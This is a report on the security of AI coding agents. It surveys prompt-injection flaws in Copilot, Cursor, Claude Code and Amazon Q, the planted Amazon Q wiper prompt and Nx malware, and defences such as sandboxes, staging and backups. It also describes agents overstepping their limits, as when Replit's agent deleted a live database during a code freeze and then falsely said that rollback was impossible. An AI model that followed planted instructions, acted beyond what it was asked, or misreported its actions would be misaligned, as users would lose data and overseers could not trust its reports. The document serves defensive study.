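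Outside research gives some reason to doubt automated permission systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection?* cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which these systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. The paper also describes automated review as opaque. A developer can read an allow rule and predict what it will do, but can't predict a model's judgement that way.

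OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "not a deterministic security guarantee" and tells users to keep a well-designed sandbox as well. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer isn't a defence against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look innocent or cause damage inside the sandbox.

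Whether auto mode's model reviewer is an improvement depends on how carefully the developer reviewed commands before. For a developer who had turned off all prompts, any competent reviewer is an improvement. For one who reads every command, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence on approvals suggests that few developers read every command, and that many who think they do stop reading carefully after the first few dozen prompts.

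Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although runs started by other programs still began with manual approval. Willison drew a different lesson from the same results and resolved to work on running agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on approval by a human or a model.

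## Attacks through repositories, settings files and packages

Permission prompts, rules and model reviewers all check what an agent proposes to do. They protect the developer only if the agent is using the settings the developer chose and nothing runs before the check. During 2025, security researchers broke one or both conditions in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, often with little more than a file in a project folder.

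### What a project contains

Even before coding agents, opening a stranger's project could run code, because code editors can run tasks that a project defines. Since 2021, VS Code has asked users whether they trust a folder's authors. Programmers download strangers' code all the time, and they usually assume that a project is only data until somebody runs it. Coding agents made opening an unfamiliar project much riskier.

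If a developer downloads a small library and asks an agent how to use it, several things in or around the project can affect the developer's computer.

| Item | What the developer sees | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| README file or code comment | An explanation | Follow an instruction hidden in it |
| Instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` | Advice for contributors | Apply the advice to the whole session |
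| Issue (a bug report or request on the project's page) | A stranger's message | Treat the message as part of its task |
| Reply from an MCP server, a program that offers the agent tools or data | Often nothing | Follow an instruction in the reply |
| The agent's settings file | Preferences | Change which actions need approval, or run commands at start-up |
| List of MCP servers | Names of tools | Start each one as a program |

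An issue can reach the agent without the developer pasting it anywhere. GitHub Codespaces provides ready-made development machines in the cloud, with GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, built in. According to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026), Copilot automatically processed the text of an issue there, so hidden instructions in it could have let an attacker take control of the repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally post an issue on a public project. Orca Security found the flaw, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched it.

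Text in an issue or a README has to mislead the model before it can do harm, and the model may refuse, whereas ordinary software reads a settings file and does what it specifies. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components, of which only 41 depended on a language model's behaviour. Another 75 were in software built around a model but didn't depend on its behaviour, and the rest were unrelated to language models. In 20 of the 41, a program executed code or an expression that the model had written, as LangChain's LLMMathChain did.

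That sample doesn't cover commercial editors such as Cursor, where the proportions may be different. But the distinction still applies, and it limits what better models can achieve, because training a model to resist planted text can't prevent attacks that don't involve the model.

### Agents that could loosen their own permissions

Exploiting the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 did require the model to act. Johann Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could create and change project files without approval and saved the changes immediately. The project folder could also hold the editor's settings, including one that turned off every confirmation. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, text planted in a source file, web page or issue could get the agent to turn off its approval prompts and then run commands with the developer's rights. Auto-GPT had a similar flaw in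 2023, when code inside its container could edit the file that defined the container.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. At least two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had found it independently. This suggests the flaw wasn't hard to find. Rehberger thought a routine security review of the design should have caught it.

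The setting that turned off confirmations was one of several routes of attack. Rehberger also found that Copilot could edit the file that defines a project's tasks, or add MCP servers. Many developers use more than one agent in the same folder, so one agent could rewrite another's list of allowed commands. Protecting a single setting therefore leaves the other routes open.

Rehberger preferred to have a person approve every file change. That would have stopped this attack if the person had read the change, but a coding agent edits files constantly, and people stop reading approval prompts when there are too many. It makes more sense to let the agent edit source code freely and block changes to files that control permissions, as some later sandboxes do.

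A review screen doesn't protect users if an edit takes effect before they can respond. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that planted text could make Cursor's agent propose a change to the user's list of MCP servers. Tenable's *FAQ CVE-2025-54135 CVE-2025-54136 Vulnerabilities in Cursor CurXecute MCPoison* describes an example in which the text arrived in a Slack message. Cursor applied the change and started the new server before the user could reject the suggestion, even though the screen still offered that choice. According to SecurityWeek, Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-54135, in version 1.3.

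### Approval that outlived what the user had approved

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports another Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54136. Once a user had approved an MCP server's configuration, Cursor trusted it indefinitely, however much it changed. For example, a developer might read and accept the settings of a harmless server that a colleague had added to a shared project. If somebody later replaced the command in those settings, Cursor would run the new one without asking.

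An attacker needed permission to change the shared project, or some other way to write files on the developer's computer. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, gives a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which takes this requirement into account. For most teams, the danger was a stolen account or a hostile contributor. A successful attacker got lasting access, because the command could run again in later sessions.

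Check Point researchers found the flaw and reported it on 16 July 2025. Version 1.3, released later that month, prompts the user for approval again whenever an entry in the MCP settings changes. This is a good use of a prompt, since the settings change rarely and each change matters. But the check covers only the entry, so if the entry starts a script in the project, someone could change the script without triggering a prompt. Approving `npm test` has the same limitation, because the code it runs can change after the user approves the command.

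### Project code that ran before the user decided

When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether they trust the files there. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that weakened this safeguard. All three involved a settings file that Claude Code reads from the project so that everyone on a team has the same configuration.

The earliest report, on 21 July 2025, concerned *hooks*, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points, for example to format a file after each edit. A project could define a hook that ran at start-up. The trust question included a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which Donenfeld and Vanunu took to mean that another prompt would follow. Instead, once the user had agreed to trust the folder, the hook ran in the background without another prompt. On 26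 August, Anthropic finished a fix that shows a stronger warning when a project contains such settings.

CVE-2025-59536 was worse, because the user didn't have to agree to anything. A project's settings could mark the project's MCP servers as approved, and Claude Code started them before the user had answered the trust question. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) notes that the user still had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. This is a weak safeguard, since trying out an unfamiliar project is an ordinary reason to start the program. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no project setting could start a server before the user approved it.

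The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A project could change the address where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code then sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust question. Anthropic fixed the flaw by having Claude Code send no requests until the user had answered.

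The seriousness of that leak depends on what the key gives access to. An individual might lose little more than money. In a team, however, several keys can share one storage area, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key let them read, add and delete files that other people had uploaded. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists a severity of 5.3, while Rashidi gives 7.5, which seems fairer for teams.

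Anthropic had fixed a related flaw earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how add-ons for Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, could run a project's code before the trust question. Hooks, MCP servers, network requests and Yarn are unrelated features, and each needed its own repair. Loading nothing from a folder until the user answers would be safer, since developers will keep adding features that read a project's files.

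### Whether trusting a folder settles the matter

Some vendors argue that once a user trusts a folder, the user is responsible for whatever its contents do. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a case where the planted text was in a filename. The vendor replied that this wasn't a security issue because VS Code's own trust prompt, Workspace Trust, should deal with it.

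This argument has some merit, because a trust prompt would be pointless if the editor kept blocking everything after the user said yes, and no editor can examine every file for the user. But the Workspace Trust prompt concerns the people who wrote a folder's files, and an agent working there also reads issues, packages and web pages by other people. A developer may rightly trust a project's owner and know nothing about the person who posted an issue yesterday. The prompt also appears before the developer has looked at anything, and refusing usually means working without the agent.

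Amazon Web Services (AWS) treated a similar case as a flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a problem in the software behind Amazon Q, its coding assistant. Commands in a project's settings could run automatically when a user opened the project. This happened only if the user agreed to trust the project when asked, but AWS still issued a fix. That seems the better policy, because agreeing to trust a project isn't the same as agreeing to run every command in its settings.

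### What the records show about harm

| Flaw | Reported to the vendor | Public record | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | Visual Studio 2022, version 17.14.12 | 7.8 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | 16 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Cursor 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | Claude Code 1.0.111 | 8.7 |
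| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 | Claude Code 2.0.65 | 5.3 |

The records for these four flaws include no reports of real attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds its own assessment to many entries in the catalogue and marked all four "exploitation: none", including MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026).

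This evidence is reassuring but limited. CISA made each assessment within three days of the record's publication, so the assessments can't rule out later attacks on people who hadn't updated. Such an attack might also leave few traces, since the victim would see an agent behaving normally. Still, in all four cases researchers told the vendor privately, and users who accepted automatic updates to Claude Code received the fixes.

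### The tampered Amazon Q extension

An attacker who can change the agent itself doesn't need a developer to open a malicious project. In July 2025, someone got a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. The prompt contained instructions to return the computer to a nearly new state by deleting the user's files, and to delete resources in the user's cloud account. 404 Media published the first public report, *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

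The person who claimed responsibility said they had submitted a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July and then received administrator access, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an overly permissive GitHub access token in the extension's build system. This was an ordinary failure of least privilege, and a language model would have been involved only in the deletion itself.

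Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying the company had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted".

The newsletter Last Week in AWS asked how Amazon could have confirmed that. The objection is fair, because the extension had about 950,000 installations and the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the victim's computer, where Amazon couldn't see it.

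INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, provides better evidence than Amazon's statement. It explains that the added code did run when VS Code loaded the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the agent, so the prompt never reached a model. Amazon's conclusion is probably right, but a mistake in the attacker's code (or, on the attacker's account, a deliberate choice to make the prompt harmless) protected its customers, without any need for a permission rule or sandbox.

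### Nx: malware that used the victim's own agents

The attack on Nx a month later did cause harm. Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, and its packages have millions of downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions to npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. They had stolen the project's publishing token through a weakness in its automated GitHub workflow. The altered versions were available for a few hours before npm removed them.

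Packages on npm can run a script as soon as someone installs them. In this case the script collected passwords and access tokens, then published them in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It also checked the computer for the AI command-line tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission checks switched off and a prompt to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets.

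The security company Wiz later counted about 2,180 affected GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories, many of them private repositories that the attackers had made public using the stolen tokens. Nx is therefore the clearest case of real damage in this group, although it is uncertain how much the AI tools contributed. The script took GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code, and would have worked on a computer with no agent installed.

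An agent gives an attacker's malware a flexible search tool that is already signed in, though it adds no new rights, because a script that runs as the user can already read whatever the user can. The model can recognise a password file with an unusual name, so the attacker doesn't have to list the places to look, as a fixed script requires. The search may also look like normal work to security software, since a developer's agent reads files all day.

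The malware gave the agent its request directly, as a user would, instead of hiding instructions in text the agent might read, and the agent had no way to distinguish that request from a user's. An option that skips all permission checks is therefore a risk even to developers who never use it, because any program on their computer can turn it on. After the attack, the Nx team changed how it publishes packages so that it no longer relies on a long-lived token that someone could steal.

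### How widespread the flaws were

Rehberger published a report nearly every day in August 2025 under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". By mid-month he had covered ten products, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin, OpenHands and Google's Jules. Willison (2025) notes in *The Summer of Johann* that all of them were vulnerable to classic prompt injection, almost three years after people started discussing it.

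In December 2025, Marzouk, one of the people who had found the Copilot flaw, published a larger set of flaws under the name IDEsaster (an IDE is a code editor with built-in programming tools). He reported more than 30 flaws, of which 24 had received CVE numbers. They affected more than ten products, including every one he tested.

Marzouk said the problem arose because companies had added agents to old editors without reconsidering the editors' existing features. For example, some editors automatically fetch a web address that appears in a certain kind of file. This is harmless when the developer wrote the file, but if an agent can write it, planted text can make the agent put private data into the address, and the editor then sends the data out. The 2023 leak from ChatGPT worked in much the same way. The agent's tools may behave correctly throughout such an attack, so a vendor that examines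 only the agent will miss it.

These totals depend on how hard people looked as well as how bad the software was. The Pwn2Own contest is a somewhat better test, because contestants must demonstrate a working attack under fixed rules. Rashidi reports that its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, added a coding-agent category to the 2026 Berlin event, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets.

The attack had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent during a common use, through something the contestant controlled, such as a repository, web page or media file. Getting the model to say something forbidden didn't count, nor did any attack that required the user to have switched off permission checks, the kind of careless setting that companies often blame for accidents.

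Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. One entry broke Codex with a single flaw in how it handled special characters in its input, and won $40,000. Two separate entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws already reported to the vendor, which Pwn2Own calls collisions. Those flaws still worked in the versions tested. The event paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, but these totals cover every category, so they don't measure how insecure coding agents are.

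### Two rules for designers

Vendors can fix each of these flaws, but there were so many that some people looked for a general rule. The "lethal trifecta", which Willison described in June 2025, can serve as one. By this rule, an agent shouldn't combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops an attacker from stealing the data, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

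The trifecta is about theft. The prompt in the Amazon Q extension aimed to destroy files, which doesn't require sending anything out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published on 31 October 2025, covers this by widening the last condition. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
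- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions.

An ordinary coding agent on a developer's laptop has all three: it reads packages and issues written by strangers, can open files containing passwords, and runs commands. Following either rule therefore means giving something up.

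| Property removed | What the developer loses | What planted text or bad code could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Help with outside packages, web pages and strangers' bug reports | Little, if the developer's own files are clean |
| Sensitive data and systems | Tests against real accounts and services | Damage the project, or use the computer to attack others |
| Changes and communication | Edits, commands and downloads | Mislead the developer with bad advice |

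The middle row shows a gap in Meta's rule. An agent that reads strangers' text and can act on the world satisfies the rule as long as it has no private data, but it can still do harm. Two days after Meta published the rule, Willison (2025) objected in *Prompt injection* that this pairing wasn't safe, and that adding an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta replies that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it. That is a reasonable defence, but a developer who remembers only "two out of three is fine" will wrongly conclude that this pairing is safe.

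Meta's option of human approval has a different weakness, because people often miss a dangerous command among routine ones. Asking someone to approve 60 commands would satisfy the wording of Meta's rule but provide little protection. Approving one finished change before the agent publishes it is more realistic, because the person makes only one decision and can take time over it.

A developer can also divide the work into separate sessions. One agent could read a stranger's bug report and write a fix in an environment with no passwords and no network connection. Another agent, with access to the company's systems, could then test and publish the fix. But the stranger may have influenced the fix, so an instruction planted in the bug report could reach the second agent when it reads the fix. The separation works only if something other than a model, such as a person or a fixed set of tests,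 checks what passes between the two agents.

Models now resist planted text much better, but such burdensome rules may still be necessary because an attacker can put the same text where thousands of agents will read it. At the average success rate of 0.09% that Trajectory Labs found against Anthropic's newest models, an attack on 10,000 agents would succeed against about nine of them.

The rate may not hold, either, since attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attacks designed for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though many were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies of AI-assisted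 programming and found that most proposed defences still rely on a model's judgement. It listed enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the unsolved research problems.

Neither rule would have stopped the start-up flaws in Claude Code, because the damage happened before the model did anything. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend inspecting a project's settings folders before opening it, and reviewing changes to them as strictly as changes to source code. A team can do this for its own projects, but it is much harder for someone trying an unfamiliar library, who would have to know which folders each of their tools reads and what every setting does. That person would do better to open the project in an environment with no passwords to steal.

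## Damage without an attacker

The attacks on coding agents in 2025 depended on somebody planting text or altering software. An agent can also destroy files without an attacker, using permissions its user granted. Defences against outsiders do little to prevent this, because there is no malicious text to detect and no untrusted project to refuse. Three such accidents from 2024 and 2025 became well known, mostly through the users' own posts.

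### An agent that carried on after finishing

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was using a small home-made program that let Anthropic's Claude run shell commands and read the output. He wanted to connect from his laptop to his desktop but didn't know the desktop's address. According to his post on X, which Neowin reproduced, he asked the agent to find the computer on his network and log in as "buck", then walked away and forgot about it for ten minutes.

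The agent found the desktop and logged in. That completed the request, but the model kept issuing commands. It installed updates, including a new Linux kernel, and looked into why the installation was taking so long. It then edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue", according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, but the computer would no longer boot.

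The agent used access it already had. Shlegeris had set up login keys, so the agent needed no password, and the "buck" account could act as administrator. A second account without administrator rights would have allowed the login and blocked the updates.

The evidence for this case is Shlegeris's own account, which reports such as Red Sky Alliance's *Don't Pipe an LLM Raw into /bin/bash* repeat. The agent was his own, so there was no vendor to fix it. A damaged boot loader doesn't normally erase the files on a disk, so he probably lost time rather than data. He could have stopped the agent but didn't.

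### A live database deleted during a freeze

Replit runs a website where people build apps by describing them to a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app for the community. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the program. During the freeze the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

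The agent could do this because the app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. SaaStr reports that the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" isn't good evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible story whether or not it is true.

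The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't roll it back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and reported in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

The vendor confirmed this accident, unlike Shlegeris's. On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and that this "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and promised a planning mode for discussing changes without making them. SaaStr adds that the agent gained access to Replit's documentation so that it could describe the recovery options correctly. The details of what Lemkin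 told the agent come from him and his company.

### Eleven warnings in capital letters

According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven separate warnings in capitals during the freeze. These were text in the conversation, which the model used along with everything else there to produce its next command. The database never received the warnings. It checked only whether the agent's account had permission to delete records, which it did.

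To enforce a freeze on the data, somebody has to change what the account can do. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, an administrator could run this command first:

```sql
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE
ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public FROM agent;
```

The database would then reject any attempt by the `agent` account to add, change or delete rows, however the model had interpreted the warnings. This assumes that the account has no other route to those rights and doesn't own the tables, since an owner can delete a whole table or restore its own rights.

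Lemkin had no equivalent for the program's code. SaaStr says Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze, and doubts that the planning mode fully solves this.

Instructions are still worth giving because they make overreach less common, but they can fail in ways that a better model won't fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, found 56 in which the model hadn't followed an explicit instruction. In 28 reports, the model no longer had the instruction because the agent had dropped it from the context when shortening a long conversation to make room.

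### Files moved into a folder that didn't exist

Also in July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out Google's Gemini CLI. He asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder, according to Slashdot. The agent had permission to run commands that created folders and moved files. Its command to create the folder failed, but it moved the files as if the command had worked.

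This is destructive because a move command puts a file inside `archive` only if that folder exists. If nothing called `archive` exists, the command renames the file to `archive` instead. The table shows what can happen to three invented files when the command overwrites without asking.

| Command | If the folder exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move `a.txt` to `archive` | The folder holds `a.txt` | `a.txt` becomes a file called `archive` |
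| Move `b.txt` to `archive` | The folder holds both files | `b.txt` replaces that file |
| Move `c.txt` to `archive` | The folder holds all three | `c.txt` replaces it, and only `c.txt` survives |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one of Gupta's files and that attempts to reverse them reportedly failed. The entry relies on Gupta's report, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In it, the agent apologises for sending the files to "an unknown location". This was probably also wrong, since by Gupta's account most of the files no longer existed.

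Listing the new folder before moving anything would have exposed the mistake. Copying the files and deleting the originals only after checking the copies would have been safer still. An agent can skip either step, so the user needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent being careful.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers a wider sample than three famous cases, with 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 agents. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The sample excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

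The model took a wrong action in 130 reports, while prompt injection contributed to only 21. In one of the 130, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is shell shorthand for that folder. Among the reports of harm and attacks that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68%.

Many users couldn't get their data back. These shares cover the cases of harm or attack in which the researchers could tell.

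| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% |
| Partly lost | 17% |
| Entirely lost | 23% |

The researchers conclude that users face a poor choice between answering constant approval prompts and letting the agent run unchecked. Strict settings can make this worse because people may switch them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection to let the agent remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

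These figures count public complaints, so they can't measure how often agents cause damage. The number of reports about each product (97 for Claude Code, 32 for Gemini) also depends on how many people use it and where they complain.

### Measuring actions nobody asked for

An experiment can at least count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Qu and colleagues did this when they ran the agents through their trap-filled scenarios with approval prompts turned off.

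The researchers used stand-ins for commands such as `rm` and `git` to record each call, logged the agent's use of its built-in tools separately, and compared the files before and after each run. They applied fixed rules to determine whether the agent had gone out of scope, for example by deleting an old folder the request didn't cover, removing a login check, or searching the command history for passwords. They counted a run as overeager if it included even one such action.

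The 17.1% rate for Claude Code without a statement of scope comes from runs with GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model. It represents 13 of 76 scenarios, in all of which the agent stayed within scope once the prompt stated the limits. If the statement made no difference, each of the 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all 13 going the same way would be

2 × (1/2)¹³ = 1/4,096.

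The effect of the wording is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the 17.1% figure is a much less reliable guide to rates elsewhere. Rashidi describes the rates as "up to 17.1%", but another model reached 21.1% in the same test, and Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reached 27.7% on the full set of 500 scenarios. The 17.1% figure isn't typical either, because the researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied several other features of the scenarios, stating the limits changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

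The rules were also somewhat too strict. They flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags. Approval prompts were off, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the actions a user would have stopped, and a small overreach counts the same as a disaster.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks, across 10,000 runs of four agents with five models. It adapts scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the higher figure doesn't mean that agents got worse.

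Lim and Neo tested agents by continuing real coding sessions and found mostly mild overreach. In a simpler case, the simulated user asked only questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. The agent edited files anyway in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. Some of those edits changed only comments or notes, but a user who wants an answer and no edits would still do better with a read-only setting than with careful phrasing.

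Rashidi observes that none of the access-control papers in his survey covers unrequested actions of this kind. Such actions are hard to prevent with permissions alone, because the agent often needs the same permission for the next legitimate request. The remedies in use mostly keep valuable things away from the agent or make its actions reversible.

### Separating development from production

Software companies usually keep two databases with separate logins. Programmers experiment on the development database, which holds test records, and customers use the production database. If an agent has only the development login, it can delete everything it can reach and no customer will notice.

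Replit released separate test and production databases in beta soon after the accident, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now gives every published app its own production database. With this design, Lemkin's agent would have deleted test data.

When a user publishes an app, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the live database. If an agent removed a column that the test records didn't use, publishing could remove that column from the customers' records too. Replit warns that some of these changes need careful planning to avoid losing data.

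Separation also fails if the agent can find the production password. In an example from *SNARE*, the agents were asked only to move an old database to a new structure, but all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials. Keeping the password out of the project folder protects against this better than telling the agent not to look for it.

None of this would have helped Shlegeris or Gupta, whose agents were working on the only copy. A person at home can get a similar benefit by giving the agent a copy of the folder.

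### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system at one moment, and a rollback returns the system to it. Rashidi's survey includes DeltaBox, which saves or restores a checkpoint in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed, so an agent could take one before every command.

A rollback removes good changes along with bad ones. Suppose an app saves a checkpoint at noon, customers place 40 orders, and the agent deletes the orders table at three o'clock. Rolling back to noon restores the table without those 40 orders. Replit's rollback reverses the user's edits as well as the agent's, according to a description quoted in The Stack. Restoring one of Replit's scheduled backups replaces the current data with the older copy, and although Replit keeps the replaced data, the user needs help from its support staff to get it back.

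Many developers rely on Git, the most widely used version control program, as their checkpoint. Git covers only the files they have told it to track, and they often exclude large files and files containing passwords. It also keeps its history in a folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with the rest of the project.

No rollback can undo what has left the system. It can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again.

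### Holding changes back for review

Another approach is to stage changes, holding them in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. YoloFS, a system built by the researchers who studied the 290 reports, does this for files on Linux.

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS records the changes without altering the real files.
2. YoloFS gives the agent a list of every file that the command created, changed or deleted.
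3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to the state before the command.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Reading a secret file is irreversible, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens one.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it assumed the damage was part of the task, as when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. The user could still have rejected those changes. On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS also reduced the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

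The results are good, but the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. A build in a large project may change hundreds of files, and a tired user could accept the whole list as readily as a single command.

YoloFS covers only files that the agent reaches through it. It best suits accidents like Gupta's, because the review would have listed his files as deleted. Staging files on the user's own machine wouldn't have held back the changes made by Shlegeris's agent, which was changing a different computer over the network, or by Replit's, which was changing a database.

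### Backups the agent can't reach

Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a Cursor agent erased the live database of a company called PocketOS during a migration. The agent also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume.

The agent should therefore never hold a login that can delete backups. A company can keep backups under a separate account, or use storage that refuses deletions for a fixed period, even from an administrator. This protects against an agent with full control of the live system, which staging and permission rules may not do. The company will still lose whatever changed after the last backup, and restoring a backup can't undo a leak of secrets.

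Somebody also has to know that the backup works. SaaStr recommends recovery procedures that people have checked themselves, without relying on an AI system's information about them. Lemkin had no such procedure, and only discovered that he could recover his data when he tried a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible.

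## Operating-system sandboxes on the developer's machine

An operating-system sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs, whereas permission rules and model reviewers check a command before it runs. The agent sets the limits just before the command starts, and the kernel then blocks anything outside them.

If somebody changes the script that an approved `npm test` command runs so that it overwrites a file in the developer's home folder, the command still starts without a prompt. But in a sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder, the kernel blocks the write.

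OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes operating-system sandboxing as a clearer trust model because users rely on enforced limits as well as the agent's intentions. This is an improvement, but users now also have to trust the kernel and the code that turns their settings into rules, and they have to choose sensible settings.

### One command through Codex CLI

By August 2025, Codex CLI by default asked the developer only before leaving the working folder or using the network, according to the *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) page of its documentation. For example, if a developer starts Codex in a project folder called `shop`, asks it to repair a failing test, and the model requests `npm test`, Codex runs the command without asking unless it needs to leave `shop` or use the network.

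1. Codex looks up the sandbox mode. Normally this is `workspace-write`, which lets commands change files in `shop` and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and keeps them off the network. In a folder that the user hasn't yet trusted, Codex may start in read-only mode.
2. Codex turns the mode into rules that the operating system can enforce. The rules list the folders the command may write to and any exceptions inside them.
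3. Codex starts the command under those rules. On Linux, a helper program does this. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, explains that the helper reads the policy, restricts itself and then replaces itself with the command, which therefore begins with the restrictions in force.
4. `npm` starts the test program, which may start others. They all inherit the limits, so a script can't escape by handing its work to another program.
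5. The tests write a report in `shop`, which the rules allow. One test also tries to download sample data, but the kernel refuses the connection and the test fails with an error.
6. The error goes back to the model. If the task needs the download, the agent asks for permission to cross the boundary. OpenAI (2026) explains that a user can approve the action once, or approve that type of action for the session.

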